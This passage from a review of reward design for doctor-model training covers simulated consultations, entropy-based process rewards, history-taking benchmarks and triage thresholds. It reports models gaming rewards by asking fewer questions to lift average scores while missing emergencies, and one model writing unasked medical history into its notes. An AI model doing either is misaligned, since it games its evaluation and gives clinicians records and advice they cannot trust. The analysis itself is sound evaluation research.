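Accuracy stayed at 64% when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen3-8B as the simulated patient, so the doctor model had not merely learned one simulator's phrasing. However, both simulated patients used the same lists of facts and cooperated fully. In the printed example, the doctor asks about imaging for a baby with repeated infections and is told that a chest X-ray shows "an absent thymic shadow", a phrase few parents would use. The doctor model also sees the four answer options throughout, so it only needs to ask questions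 that distinguish between them.

The method requires a simulated patient because it returns to the same point in the conversation and asks a different question, and a real patient would remember the first one.

### Paying for a fall in uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz tested process rewards on their artificial cases, for which they know the ideal way to question the patient. They trained MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, on three tasks: reviewing a prescription refill request, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the dose of an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots). The model asks a rule-based patient about one symptom or test result at a time, then chooses an action.

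With outcome-only training, the reward is the value U of that action minus 0.03 for each of n questions. The process reward adds credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition:

R = U − 0.03n + λ Σₜ (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ)

H is the entropy of the possible conditions, −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. It is 0 when the condition is certain and 0.69 when two conditions are equally likely. If an answer then makes one of those two 88% likely, the entropy falls to 0.37, a drop of about 0.33 nats. Murphy and Saenz estimate the same drop for a useful question in the dosing task.

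The coefficient λ is the reward for each nat of information. A useful question is worth asking for its information alone only if λ × 0.33 exceeds 0.03, which requires λ to be above about 0.09. Murphy and Saenz tried values above and below this threshold.

| λ | Credit for a useful question | Credit minus cost | Questions per case after training | Cases with only one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
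| 0 | 0 | −0.030 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | −0.020 | 1.24 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | +0.003 | 2.67 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | +0.036 | 4.10 | 31% |

The ideal policy asks 2.77 questions on average. With a λ of 0.03, the reward for asking is too small to change anything. At 0.2, the reward can offset the penalty for asking a question even if the answer has no effect on the dose, and the model asks too many. The simple calculation therefore predicts the amount of questioning well.

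The average number of questions is a weaker guide to the quality of the questioning. At λ = 0.1 the average looks right, but 62% of attempts still stopped after one question, so the rest must have asked at least five on average. The untrained model was similar, averaging 2.76 questions, with 74% of attempts stopping after one. The decisions did not improve either. Their mean value, without the extra credit, was −0.022 before training, −0.036 at λ = 0.1 and −0.091 at λ = 0.2. There was little to gain in this task, since even ideal questioning is worth only 0.075 more than giving every patient the same dose.

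Murphy and Saenz call their method credit-assignment GRPO, but it adds the credits for all the questions into one reward for the dialogue, and GRPO then treats every question in the attempt alike. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving only the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. The model therefore earns the bonus for finishing with little uncertainty, whichever questions it asked.

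This can penalize the right question in a rare emergency. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of a dangerous condition, an entropy of 0.20. An alarming answer that raises the chance to 50% also raises the entropy to 0.69. At λ = 0.2, an attempt that stops there loses 0.10 for asking the right question, on top of the usual penalty for asking. The question still reduces uncertainty on average across all patients, but GRPO compares attempts at the same case, and in this case the answer is always alarming. The attempt can recover the loss by asking more questions until the danger is clear, or by choosing an action valuable enough to outweigh it.

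Entropy also doesn't measure whether an answer matters. A question that separates two conditions with the same treatment earns credit, although its answer cannot change the advice. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding the expected improvement in the decision instead.

### Fewer questions and missed emergencies

Asking can help more in the chest and abdominal pain task, where ideal questioning is worth 0.161 more than the best fixed action. The table shows each model's score without the extra credit. In the "separate phases" variant, the model first practises only asking, then only deciding.

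| Training | Mean value | Value on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Process reward, λ = 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, final | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The ideal policy asks about 3.9 questions. Outcome-only training raised the model's mean value but moved its question count further from 3.9 and made it worse on high-risk cases. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the ideal policy requests four findings and starts emergency treatment, scoring 0.83. The outcome-trained model most often requested one finding and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, scoring 0.17.

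This habit raises the mean reward. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. Losing 0.66 on each lowers the mean by 0.022, while asking one fewer question in each of the other 58 raises it by 0.029. The model cannot tell in advance which patients are emergencies, so it scores higher by asking every patient fewer questions. The penalty for each question contributes to this as much as the lack of process credit does. ResidencyRL also scores whole consultations but has no length penalty before turn 30, and its consultations grew longer.

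The process reward recovered most of the loss on high-risk cases, but the model still asked too few questions, only 1.1 to 1.5 even in those cases. The same λ of 0.2 had produced too many questions in the dosing task, so developers cannot carry a setting over from one kind of decision to another.

Two high-risk cases are too few to establish either the harm or the repair. The 35 moderate cases give better evidence for the process reward. After training with it, at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the ideal score in 67% of these cases, compared with 38% after outcome-only training. This measure is lenient, since one good attempt in 12 is enough. Murphy and Saenz repeated both kinds of training three times, and the ranges of the mean values overlapped.

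Separating the phases looked best at step 40, but Murphy and Saenz chose that step using the test cases, and the advantage on high-risk cases had disappeared by step 60. The model still asked the extra questions, which were a burden in harmless cases, where the share with at least one near-ideal attempt fell from 48% to 4%.

### When the model already asks well

Most developers train a model on examples before using rewards, as Baichuan-M2's developers did. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first fine-tuned the model on 800 dialogues that showed careful questioning. One of their cases is a request for more lisinopril or a similar drug. Under the ideal policy, the model asks whether kidney function is declining, whether the decline is severe and whether the patient is dehydrated, then adjusts the dose.

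| Training | Mean value | Value on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Careful examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then process reward, λ = 0.2 | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The examples made the model safer in high-risk cases but too thorough in harmless ones, which lowered the mean. Reinforcement learning raised the mean by cutting questions, but both models trained this way ended up worse in high-risk cases than the one with no training. The process reward only delayed this decline. At an early checkpoint, the model trained with it still had a value of 0.205 on high-risk cases, while the model trained only on outcomes had already fallen to −0.007. A developer who looked only at the mean would have concluded that both rewards had improved the model.

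This result comes from seven high-risk cases and one training run of each kind. The model is small, and its simulated patients never give vague or mistaken answers. A larger model might keep more of its careful habits, and real patients would make relying on one answer riskier. But the pressure to ask fewer questions would remain, because it comes from the reward.

Murphy and Saenz also tried to repair a model whose training examples contained too few emergencies. When they removed every high-risk example, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those examples, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. For each of the 14 high-risk test cases, at least one of 12 attempts was close to ideal, although the typical attempt was poor.

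Training with the process reward raised the average value on those cases from −0.285 to 0.092. But the share of them with a near-ideal attempt fell from 100% to 14%, because the model gradually asked less instead of learning from its few good attempts. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding more high-risk examples before reinforcement learning, sampling dangerous cases more often during it, or giving them a separate reward.

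## Rewards for history-taking and for asking about missing context

Many of the models Murphy and Saenz trained learned to ask fewer questions, but ResidencyRL's doctor model learned to ask more. Liévin and colleagues compared it with the original Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 new cases. A judge scored four parts of the history from 1 to 5, where 1 means the doctor never raised the subject and 3 means it covered the basics but missed something relevant to the patient.

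| Part of the history | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 3.85 | 4.34 |
| Medicines and earlier illnesses | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Exposures, such as travel | 2.27 | 3.39 |
| Social circumstances and lifestyle | 1.31 | 2.64 |

The model improved most on the subjects it had neglected. Before training, it hardly ever asked about work, home life or habits, and even after training its average score for these was lower than for the basics. Its score for asking about medicines and earlier illnesses, which decide the swollen-lips case, rose by about half a point.

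Another 200 cases had difficult or deceptive patients. For these, the judge also checked whether the doctor left out any essential questions, such as one about suicide for a patient with signs of depression. The original model failed this check in 65.5% of cases and the trained model in 43.5%.

### Where the questioning stops

The median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23 within 100 training steps, and the usual range widened from 13–24 turns to 16–32. History scores rose quickly for the first 75 steps and then levelled off.

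The length penalty, which starts at turn 30 to prevent exhaustive questioning, is large compared with the direct reward for a thorough history. One extra point on one of the four history scores adds

3 × 1/9 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/48 ≈ 0.02

to the reward. The 3 and the 1/9 come from the reward formula, the first 1/4 is the share of each part of the history, and the last 1/4 converts a point on the five-point scale. All the gains in the table together add only about 0.07, less than the 0.1 that the model loses by reaching turn 30. Liévin and colleagues report that the model still kept pushing against the limit, perhaps because late questions sometimes improved the diagnosis or the plan.

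Longer consultations were not always more complete. Liévin and colleagues also gave the original model five complete consultations as examples in its prompt, without training it. The table shows the four history scores on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Completeness of the history | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.401 | 16.8 |
| Original model, shown five of the best consultations from training | 0.521 | 22.3 |
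| Trained model | 0.622 | 19.9 |

The examples produced just over half of the improvement in completeness, but also the longest consultations. Using five of the original model's own best consultations as examples lowered its score to 0.358. Reinforcement learning therefore improved completeness more than these examples did, and in fewer turns.

### Evidence further from the training set-up

These results come from the same case generator, simulated patient and judge used in training. Liévin and colleagues accept that the results mainly show the model learned to raise its reward, and they use other tests as their main evidence. The table orders the tests roughly by how much they differ from training.

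| Test | What differs from training | Original model → trained model |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the training generator | Only the cases | Completeness of the history 0.40 → 0.62 |
| AMIE's three-visit exam, in simulation | Cases and rubric | Clinical skills 79.6% → 84.8% |
| AgentClinic, exam cases | Cases, simulated patient and scoring | Right diagnosis 81.4% → 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | Cases, simulated patient and scoring | Right diagnosis 53.5% → 60.0% |
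| CRAFT-MD consultations | Cases, simulated patient and scoring | Right diagnosis 58.1% → 62.8% |
| Consultations read by clinicians | Cases, simulation set-up and human judges | Clinicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of pairs |

On AgentClinic, the trained model made nine more correct diagnoses in 215 exam cases and 13 more in 200 hospital cases. Neither gain is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.08). The model did ask more in the hospital cases, where consultations lengthened from 11.2 turns to 15.8. Both AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD score the diagnosis, so they measure the questioning only indirectly.

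CRAFT-MD presents the same 1,273 cases both as complete cases for the model to read and as conversations in which it has to get the information from a simulated patient. Comparing the results can help distinguish improvements in questioning from improvements in diagnosis.

| How the model gets the information | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the complete case | 81.3% | 84.5% | 3.2 points |
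| Questions a simulated patient | 58.1% | 62.8% | 4.7 points |
| Difference | 23.2 points | 21.7 points | |

Training raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points in consultations and by 3.2 points when it could read the whole case. Better questioning should not affect the second figure, because the model didn't need to ask for anything. It may account for the 1.5-point difference, but this is uncertain because Liévin and colleagues found none of the individual CRAFT-MD gains significant. The trained model was still more than 20 points less accurate when it had to ask for the information than when it could read the whole case.

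### What clinicians saw in the transcripts

The strongest evidence about the questioning itself is the physicians' blinded comparison of 97 pairs of consultations. They preferred the trained model's information gathering in 88 pairs. On a scale from −2 (original much better) to +2 (trained much better), the average for information gathering was +1.42, the highest for any aspect they rated. Both models used prompts and tools that Google had tuned for the original model, which should have made it harder for the trained model to show an advantage.

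The physicians preferred the trained model's diagnostic assessment in only 64 pairs. So in at least 24 pairs, a physician thought the trained model had gathered information better but did not think its diagnosis was better. The cases may have left little room for improvement, since an automated judge gave the original model's diagnoses an average of 4.98 out of 5 across the full set of 299.

A fuller history can still matter when the diagnosis is obvious. In one case, a 64-year-old man had twice lost the ability to speak properly that morning, which suggested a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The original model asked one compound question about his symptoms and ended the conversation. It then listed high blood pressure and diabetes in its notes without having asked about either. The man did have both, so a judge would have needed the transcript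 as well as his case record to see that the model had made these entries up.

The trained model asked about the patient's illnesses, medicines and family, and the patient said his father had died of a stroke. The reviewing physician thought this history was better but wondered whether someone who needs emergency care should have to answer more questions first.

### The burden of being questioned

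A physician can skim a transcript of twenty questions, but the patient has to think about each one and type an answer, perhaps while in pain. Thorough questioning that impresses a reader can therefore tire the patient. None of the ResidencyRL tests measured this burden.

The oncologists who reviewed the cancer consultations found that the trained model took more targeted histories and asked more systematically about exposures, family history and genetic risk. But they thought its habit of asking several questions in one turn could make patients' answers less complete.

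The length penalty may encourage this habit because it counts turns rather than questions. In the printed swollen-lips consultation, the doctor model asks 23 questions in 15 messages, eight of which contain two questions. A model near turn 30 can avoid the penalty by combining its questions, but the patient still has just as much to answer.

Patients may not welcome the persistence that a physician praised in the fistula case. When the trained model asked about pregnancy a second time, the simulated patient replied, "Why are you asking me so many questions about this?" She had still not answered when the printed exchange ended, and a real patient might have closed the chat.

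Even if only 2% of the remaining patients gave up at each turn, about 70% would complete an 18-turn consultation (0.98¹⁸) and 63% would complete one of 23 turns. The five extra turns would have to help the remaining patients enough to make up for losing another 7 in every 100. The real dropout rate could be much lower or higher, and it probably depends on how ill people feel and whether a clinician is waiting at the end.

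### Other models trained to take a history

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this burden by instructing the doctor model to ask only one question per turn. They trained the model, DoctorAgent-RL, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on 1,000 example dialogues and then using GRPO, with rewards for the diagnosis, the information obtained and following the consultation rules. Each training consultation had a randomly chosen turn limit.

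On 2,082 simulated test cases, the model scored 53.9 out of 100 for its diagnoses and recommendations, as graded by another language model. Feng and colleagues then removed one part of the training at a time.

| Version | Score compared with the full method | Length of consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues only | 6.5 points lower | Longest of these versions |
| Rewards only | 5.5 points lower | Shortest of these versions |
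| Both, but with a fixed turn limit | 1.2 points lower | Stuck to the limit used in training, even when told a different one |

The examples taught the model to keep asking questions, and the rewards then made its consultations shorter and more accurate. In ResidencyRL, rewards made consultations longer. The results are compatible because the first model started out asking too many questions and the ResidencyRL model too few. The version with the fixed limit had learned how long a consultation usually lasts, which is less useful than learning when it has enough information.

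Blinded evaluators also scored dialogues for 100 of these cases. DoctorAgent-RL ranked first for diagnosis, question quality and coverage of the relevant information, but not for the reasonableness of its recommendations. Llama 3.1 70B broke the one-question rule and covered more information as a result. Breaking the rule only helps if the patient answers every question, and a simulated patient may do that more readily than a tired real one.

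Lai and colleagues tested their own model, Doctor-R1, alongside DoctorAgent-RL and others on the MAQuE benchmark. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Right diagnosis | Coverage of relevant information | Relevance of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, from which they trained Doctor-R1 | 49.0 | 33.5 | 74.1 |
| Doctor-R1 | 60.0 | 38.5 | 87.5 |
| DoctorAgent-RL | 50.0 | 35.4 | 74.9 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 90.8 |
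| GPT-5 | 67.0 | 29.5 | 91.3 |

Doctor-R1 improved on its starting model in every column, with a larger gain in relevance than in coverage. GPT-5 diagnosed best of the five models while collecting the least information. It may have more medical knowledge, but its result is a reason not to reward a model just for how much information it collects. Early questions also accounted for most of the improvement in Doctor-R1's accuracy, which rose from 36% after one turn to 58% after five, close to its final score on MAQuE.

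Lai and colleagues also had five people without medical training compare pairs of transcripts from a patient's point of view. The five preferred Doctor-R1 for coherence, clarity, empathy and how well it followed the conversation's requirements. But they too only read the transcripts and did not have to answer the questions.

Baichuan-M3 has the highest history-taking score relative to physicians, but its developers built the test. The test, ScanBench, has 303 cases with an average of 29 checklist items each, about half of them marked as critical to the diagnosis or to ruling out danger. *Baichuan-M3* reports that the model scored 74.9 for its questioning and GPT-5.2 scored 62.5. Hospital physicians with at least five years' experience scored more than 20 points below Baichuan-M3.

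A checklist this long favours a model trained on rubrics. A physician who stops asking once the answer is clear loses credit for every remaining item. Baichuan-M3 also outscored the physicians on the final diagnosis, so its extra questions may have been useful. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of those questions from that of the model's medical knowledge.

Most models soon reached similar scores on clarifying the symptoms the patient had mentioned. Baichuan-M3 scored higher in longer conversations because it asked about related problems the patient had not brought up. These later questions are the most likely to reveal a hidden cause, but a patient in a hurry may end the conversation before the model asks them.

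### Answering, asking or doing both

When a user asks which antihistamine is best for swollen lips, the model can answer straight away, ask what medicines the person takes, or do both.

The best choice depends on the chance that the user will reply, p. In the earlier example with invented values, advice based on the pill's name was worth 0.9, and treating the swelling as an allergy without asking was worth 0.76 on average. If a user who leaves without any advice gets nothing, the three choices are worth

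answer only: 0.76

ask only: 0.9p

do both: 0.9p + 0.76(1 − p)

Asking alone beats answering alone only if more than 84% of users reply. Doing both looks at least as good as either, but only if users are just as likely to reply when the question comes with an answer. A user who already has the name of an antihistamine has less reason to reply. If 90% of users would reply to a question sent alone but only 45% would reply once they had an answer, asking alone is worth 0.81 and doing both is worth 0.82, so the advantage of doing both almost disappears.

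The model can also give advice that does not depend on a reply. It could tell the user that swollen lips can be a reaction to blood pressure drugs with names ending in "-pril", and that anyone with this swelling who takes one should stop and get emergency care. This works when one fact decides the advice and users can check it themselves. With ten such facts, the answer would become a long list of conditions, and users would find a question easier to deal with.

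### How HealthBench scores context-seeking

HealthBench tests this kind of decision by giving the model a conversation and scoring its next reply. The score is the total points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the maximum available.

Context-seeking is one of seven themes that group the conversations by situation. Context awareness is one of five categories that group the criteria by skill. A model's context-seeking score therefore includes every criterion for the conversations in that theme, even those that don't reward asking a question.

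Suppose a rubric for the antihistamine question gives 8 points for asking about medicines, 7 for saying when to get emergency care and 5 for naming a suitable antihistamine. A reply that only asks about medicines scores 0.4, one that gives the warning and the drug but asks nothing scores 0.6, and one that does all three scores 1. A model can therefore raise its context-seeking score by adding advice, without asking more. Under this rubric, asking and advising in the same reply scores highest, however likely the user is to answer the question.

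In 2025, *Baichuan-M2* reported a context-seeking score of 55.8, the highest of the models it compared. Its successor scored 65.1 on HealthBench overall, up from 60.1, and *Baichuan-M3* lists context-seeking and context awareness among the areas that improved most. The developers attribute this to training on consultations, which they believe taught the model to look for missing information in other conversations too. But Baichuan-M3 is also much larger, with 235 billion parameters, up from 32 billion, and its developers trained a separate model for health advice before combining the two skills. They report no experiment that isolates the effect of the consultation training.

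Lai and colleagues provide a better comparison, because all their versions of Doctor-R1 started from the same model.

| Version | HealthBench context-seeking score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 22.8 |
| Doctor-R1, trained with GRPO | 26.4 |
| Doctor-R1 without the turn-by-turn reward | 25.2 |

Training on simulated consultations can thus improve replies in advice chats. But supervised fine-tuning alone produced about two thirds of the gain, and the reward for individual turns made little difference. GPT-5 scored 37.8 in the same evaluation, although it had collected less information than Doctor-R1 in MAQuE's consultations. DoctorAgent-RL scored 8.2, half the score of the untrained Qwen3-8B. It started from a different model, so its training may not explain the low score, but practice interviewing patients does not guarantee good replies when context is missing.

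Scores from different papers are not comparable. Lai and colleagues give Baichuan-M2 a context-seeking score of 28.2, about half the figure its developers reported. Lai and colleagues' results for the model also contain an error, because its overall score of 33.2 is higher than all seven of its theme scores, which is impossible if each conversation belongs to one theme.

HealthBench also stops after the model's reply. A question earns the same credit however likely users are to answer it, and the model never has to use the answer. A training simulator could have some users leave without replying. To set a realistic rate, developers would need to know how often real users answer such questions and how often the answers change the advice.

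## Rewards for sending patients to urgent care

A full history helps a patient only if the advice that follows has the right urgency. Rewarding the right urgency is hard, partly because emergencies are rare. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who consult a doctor model, 20 need an emergency department. A model that never sends anyone there gives 98% of them the right advice but misses every emergency. A model that sends everyone misses none, but it sends 980 people unnecessarily. A model can therefore score well on accuracy alone, or on missed emergencies alone, without any medical knowledge.

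A missed emergency can kill the patient, while a needless visit usually wastes time and money and makes other patients wait longer. A reward has to assign a penalty to each error, and those penalties determine how cautious the model becomes.

### The threshold for escalating

Let p be the chance that the patient has an emergency. If the doctor model does not escalate, it risks the cost of under-triage, C_under, with probability p. If it escalates, it risks the cost of over-triage, C_over, with probability 1 − p. Escalating has the lower expected cost when

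(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed emergency and a needless referral are equally bad, the model should send the patient to urgent care only when an emergency is more likely than not. If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad, the model should do so whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5%. A doctor model that puts the chance at 20% for the woman with the swollen lips should therefore send her to urgent care in the second case but not the first.

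Changing the penalties reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the model has to estimate p more accurately, which it can do by taking a history. Once the woman mentions lisinopril, p may rise to 90%, and the model should escalate under either set of penalties.

### What ResidencyRL pays for the right urgency

In ResidencyRL, the management plan is worth up to 1 point of the 3-point reward, and urgency accounts for 0.2 of that point. A separate 3-point penalty for under-triage applies only in the 2% of training cases with a difficult or deceptive patient. The table gives the thresholds these figures imply if each error loses the whole urgency score and nothing else changes. These illustrative thresholds do not come from Liévin and colleagues.

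| Case | Cost of under-triage | Cost of over-triage | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Ordinary, if the judge also applies the 1-point penalty for other safety problems | 1.2 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Difficult or deceptive patient | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6% |

The real threshold in ordinary cases is probably below 50%, because under-triage should also lower the scores for the plan's safety and overall quality, which are together worth another 0.5. If under-triage also lost that full 0.5 and over-triage lost only the urgency score, the threshold would be 22%.

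The doctor model also has to infer the kind of case from the conversation. If it could not distinguish the two kinds, and emergencies were equally common in both, the 3-point penalty would add only 0.06 on average to the penalty for under-triage, giving a threshold of 43%. A model that could distinguish them might learn to be cautious with evasive patients and much less cautious with straightforward ones.

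The cap on penalties also weakens the incentive to send patients to urgent care. A doctor model that has missed a red flag in a difficult case has already incurred the maximum penalty, so under-triage adds nothing further. Its threshold for urgent care then returns to 50% in the cases where it has the least information about the danger.

### Fewer missed red flags, but no less under-triage

In the 200 new cases with difficult or deceptive patients, Liévin and colleagues measured three kinds of failure besides missed critical questions.

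| Failure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Under-triaged the patient | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model missed fewer red flags, but it under-triaged nine patients, compared with eight before training. With so few cases, a modest change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The original model missed the red flag in 91 cases, but at least 83 of those patients still got advice that met the minimum urgency. Finding more red flags could therefore have prevented at most eight cases of under-triage.

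The penalty may also have applied too rarely to have much effect. If the original model under-triaged difficult patients as often in training as in this test, the penalty would have applied to only about 8 in every 10,000 attempts. The model would have learned from those attempts under GRPO, but a large penalty cannot fully make up for being applied so rarely. Murphy and Saenz had a related problem when outcome rewards raised their models' average scores but made the models worse on high-risk cases.

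In the same 200 cases, the share scoring at least 4 out of 5 for urgency did rise, from 90% to 96.5%, so the number of low scores fell from 20 to 7. At most eight of the original 20 can have been under-triage, so much of the gain probably came from other changes, such as fewer needless referrals or clearer timing. The scoring was also inconsistent. The judge flagged nine of the trained model's cases as under-triage but scored only seven below 4, so at least two cases were flagged as under-triage and also rated appropriate for urgency.

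The gains were smaller outside the training cases. On the 299 telehealth cases designed by clinicians, the urgency score rose only from 4.74 to 4.80, which was not statistically significant. Safety and triage on the cancer cases did not differ significantly either. However, the physicians who compared 97 pairs of telehealth consultations judged the trained model's plan safer in 42% of pairs and the original model's safer in 3%, with the rest tied.

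### Scoring rules that favour caution

The telehealth evaluation normally gives the lowest management score to a conversation of fewer than six turns with no management plan. But a model that correctly recognizes an emergency and refers the patient immediately gets 5 out of 5, however short the conversation. Without this exception, the judge would penalize a model for sending someone with crushing chest pain straight to hospital.

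A second rule gives a needless referral to an emergency department 4 or 5 out of 5 for safety, on the grounds that inefficient care is not necessarily dangerous. Under these rules, a model that escalated every patient would get full marks for management in every true emergency and at least 4 for safety in every other case. The two models that Liévin and colleagues compared averaged 4.73 and 4.80 for safety, so this score alone cannot distinguish good judgement from indiscriminate caution.

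Other scores discourage needless referrals. The urgency scale covers the timing and place of care, and some cases have their own criteria. One of these, rated critical, requires the doctor not to recommend urgent care for symptoms that are probably chronic. The trained model's urgency score did not fall, so there is little sign that it improved on safety by sending more patients to urgent care. However, these rules are part of the evaluation, and the training reward has no stated exception for short emergency consultations.

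### Questions before an emergency referral

That difference matters for the man who had twice lost the ability to speak properly in one morning, because the risk of a full stroke is highest in the first 48 hours after such an attack. The trained model questioned him for about ten turns, and Liévin and colleagues argue that this did not meaningfully delay his referral.

He needed an emergency department whatever the answers were, though, because his second episode had lasted more than an hour and his wife had noticed that his face looked odd. The history was still useful to the hospital, because doctors estimate the risk of stroke from facts such as age, blood pressure, diabetes and how long the symptoms lasted. A doctor model could meet both needs by telling him to get emergency care at once and asking the remaining questions while he waited for transport. The training reward gives credit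 for the history but has no separate item for giving the emergency advice first.

Advice to seek urgent care also has to reach the patient. Liévin and colleagues write that the original model directed the man to emergency care, but in the closing message they print, he is told only that a healthcare provider will review the conversation shortly. The swollen-lips consultation ends similarly, with the emergency advice only in the forms for the clinician.

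In training, the judge scores management from the urgency level, plan and notes the model files, so the model can earn the full urgency score without telling the patient to go anywhere. The penalty for revealing the clinician's plan is 2 points, ten times the full urgency score. If the judge counted "go to an emergency department now" as part of that plan, the model would learn to withhold this advice from the patient. Withholding it may be acceptable when a clinician is about to take over, but when someone is alone with a chatbot, advice in the conversation is the only way to escalate their care.

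### A test of ChatGPT Health

Millions of people already ask general-purpose chatbots how urgently they need care. Researchers tested several of them in 2026, but the tests did not compare models with and without training on simulated consultations, so the results cannot show what that training does.

The best-known test is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026). Testing began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor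 within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses for patients who could safely stay at home (65%), sending them to a doctor but never to an emergency department. These errors occurred at different thresholds on the four-level triage scale and in opposite directions, so making ChatGPT Health more cautious across the board would have reduced under-triage but increased over-triage.

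Test results made the model's triage more accurate for a sore throat but less accurate for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For a sore throat, the model over-triaged 13 of 16 patients who described only their symptoms and none who also had a negative strep test. For ketoacidosis, it sent every patient who described only symptoms to hospital but under-triaged 5 of 16 who supplied laboratory results. In some of its explanations, it called normal potassium and kidney results reassuring, although the same set of results showed ketoacidosis.

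The 64 emergency responses came from only two conditions, ketoacidosis and a worsening asthma attack, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the review file published by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a referee objected that the variations had little effect on the advice, so the 960 responses were not really separate tests. In response to the first round of reviews, the researchers had added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these patients to an emergency department, according to the supplement. Pooling the six conditions would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

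The prompts also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people add context, not for a single response to a scenario. Ramaswamy and colleagues think real users would get worse advice because they leave out symptoms the vignettes state clearly.

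### How the answer format changes the error rate

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. They used only the basic variant of each vignette. They changed the wording, the answer format or both, but kept the medical facts the same. The table shows under-triage on the four emergency vignettes.

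| Wording | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One of four letters | 20.8% |

In every free-text answer scored as under-triage, the model had recommended seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the model typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. Two judge models scored only the main recommendation, so they often classified this advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, even though a patient without a meter who followed it would go to an emergency department.

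Across all the vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A reward based on a single urgency level for each answer would misjudge many of these conditional answers, and training on it could teach the model to stop giving them.

The format had the opposite effect in a different asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that because each format produced new answers, they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

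Three physicians working from clinical guidelines decided that the asthma patient who described only symptoms had to go to an emergency department. In every format, all six models usually recommended less urgent care. The physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that someone who could still speak in full sentences had to go. A reward based on either opinion would train the model to give advice that the other side considers wrong.

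### Chatbots that err towards urgency

Psychiatric cases produced a very different pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes written with the help of a language model and checked by a psychiatrist. For each vignette, the chatbot received every relevant fact in one long message and chose among four levels of urgency.

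The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. They often identified severe deterioration but did not classify the case as an emergency because the patient showed no active suicidal intent or violence. They reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so a rule that referred only uncertain cases to a clinician would have caught none of them.

The chatbots' advice was too urgent in 763 of the 1,259 other responses, or about 61%. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time. A reward that penalized only missed emergencies would penalize these chatbots very little.

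The standard is uncertain here too, because two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time on average. When the researchers counted a case as an emergency only if at least 75% of clinicians rated it as one, under-triage rose to 8.1%. Microsoft, which employs one of the researchers, funded the clinicians' ratings.

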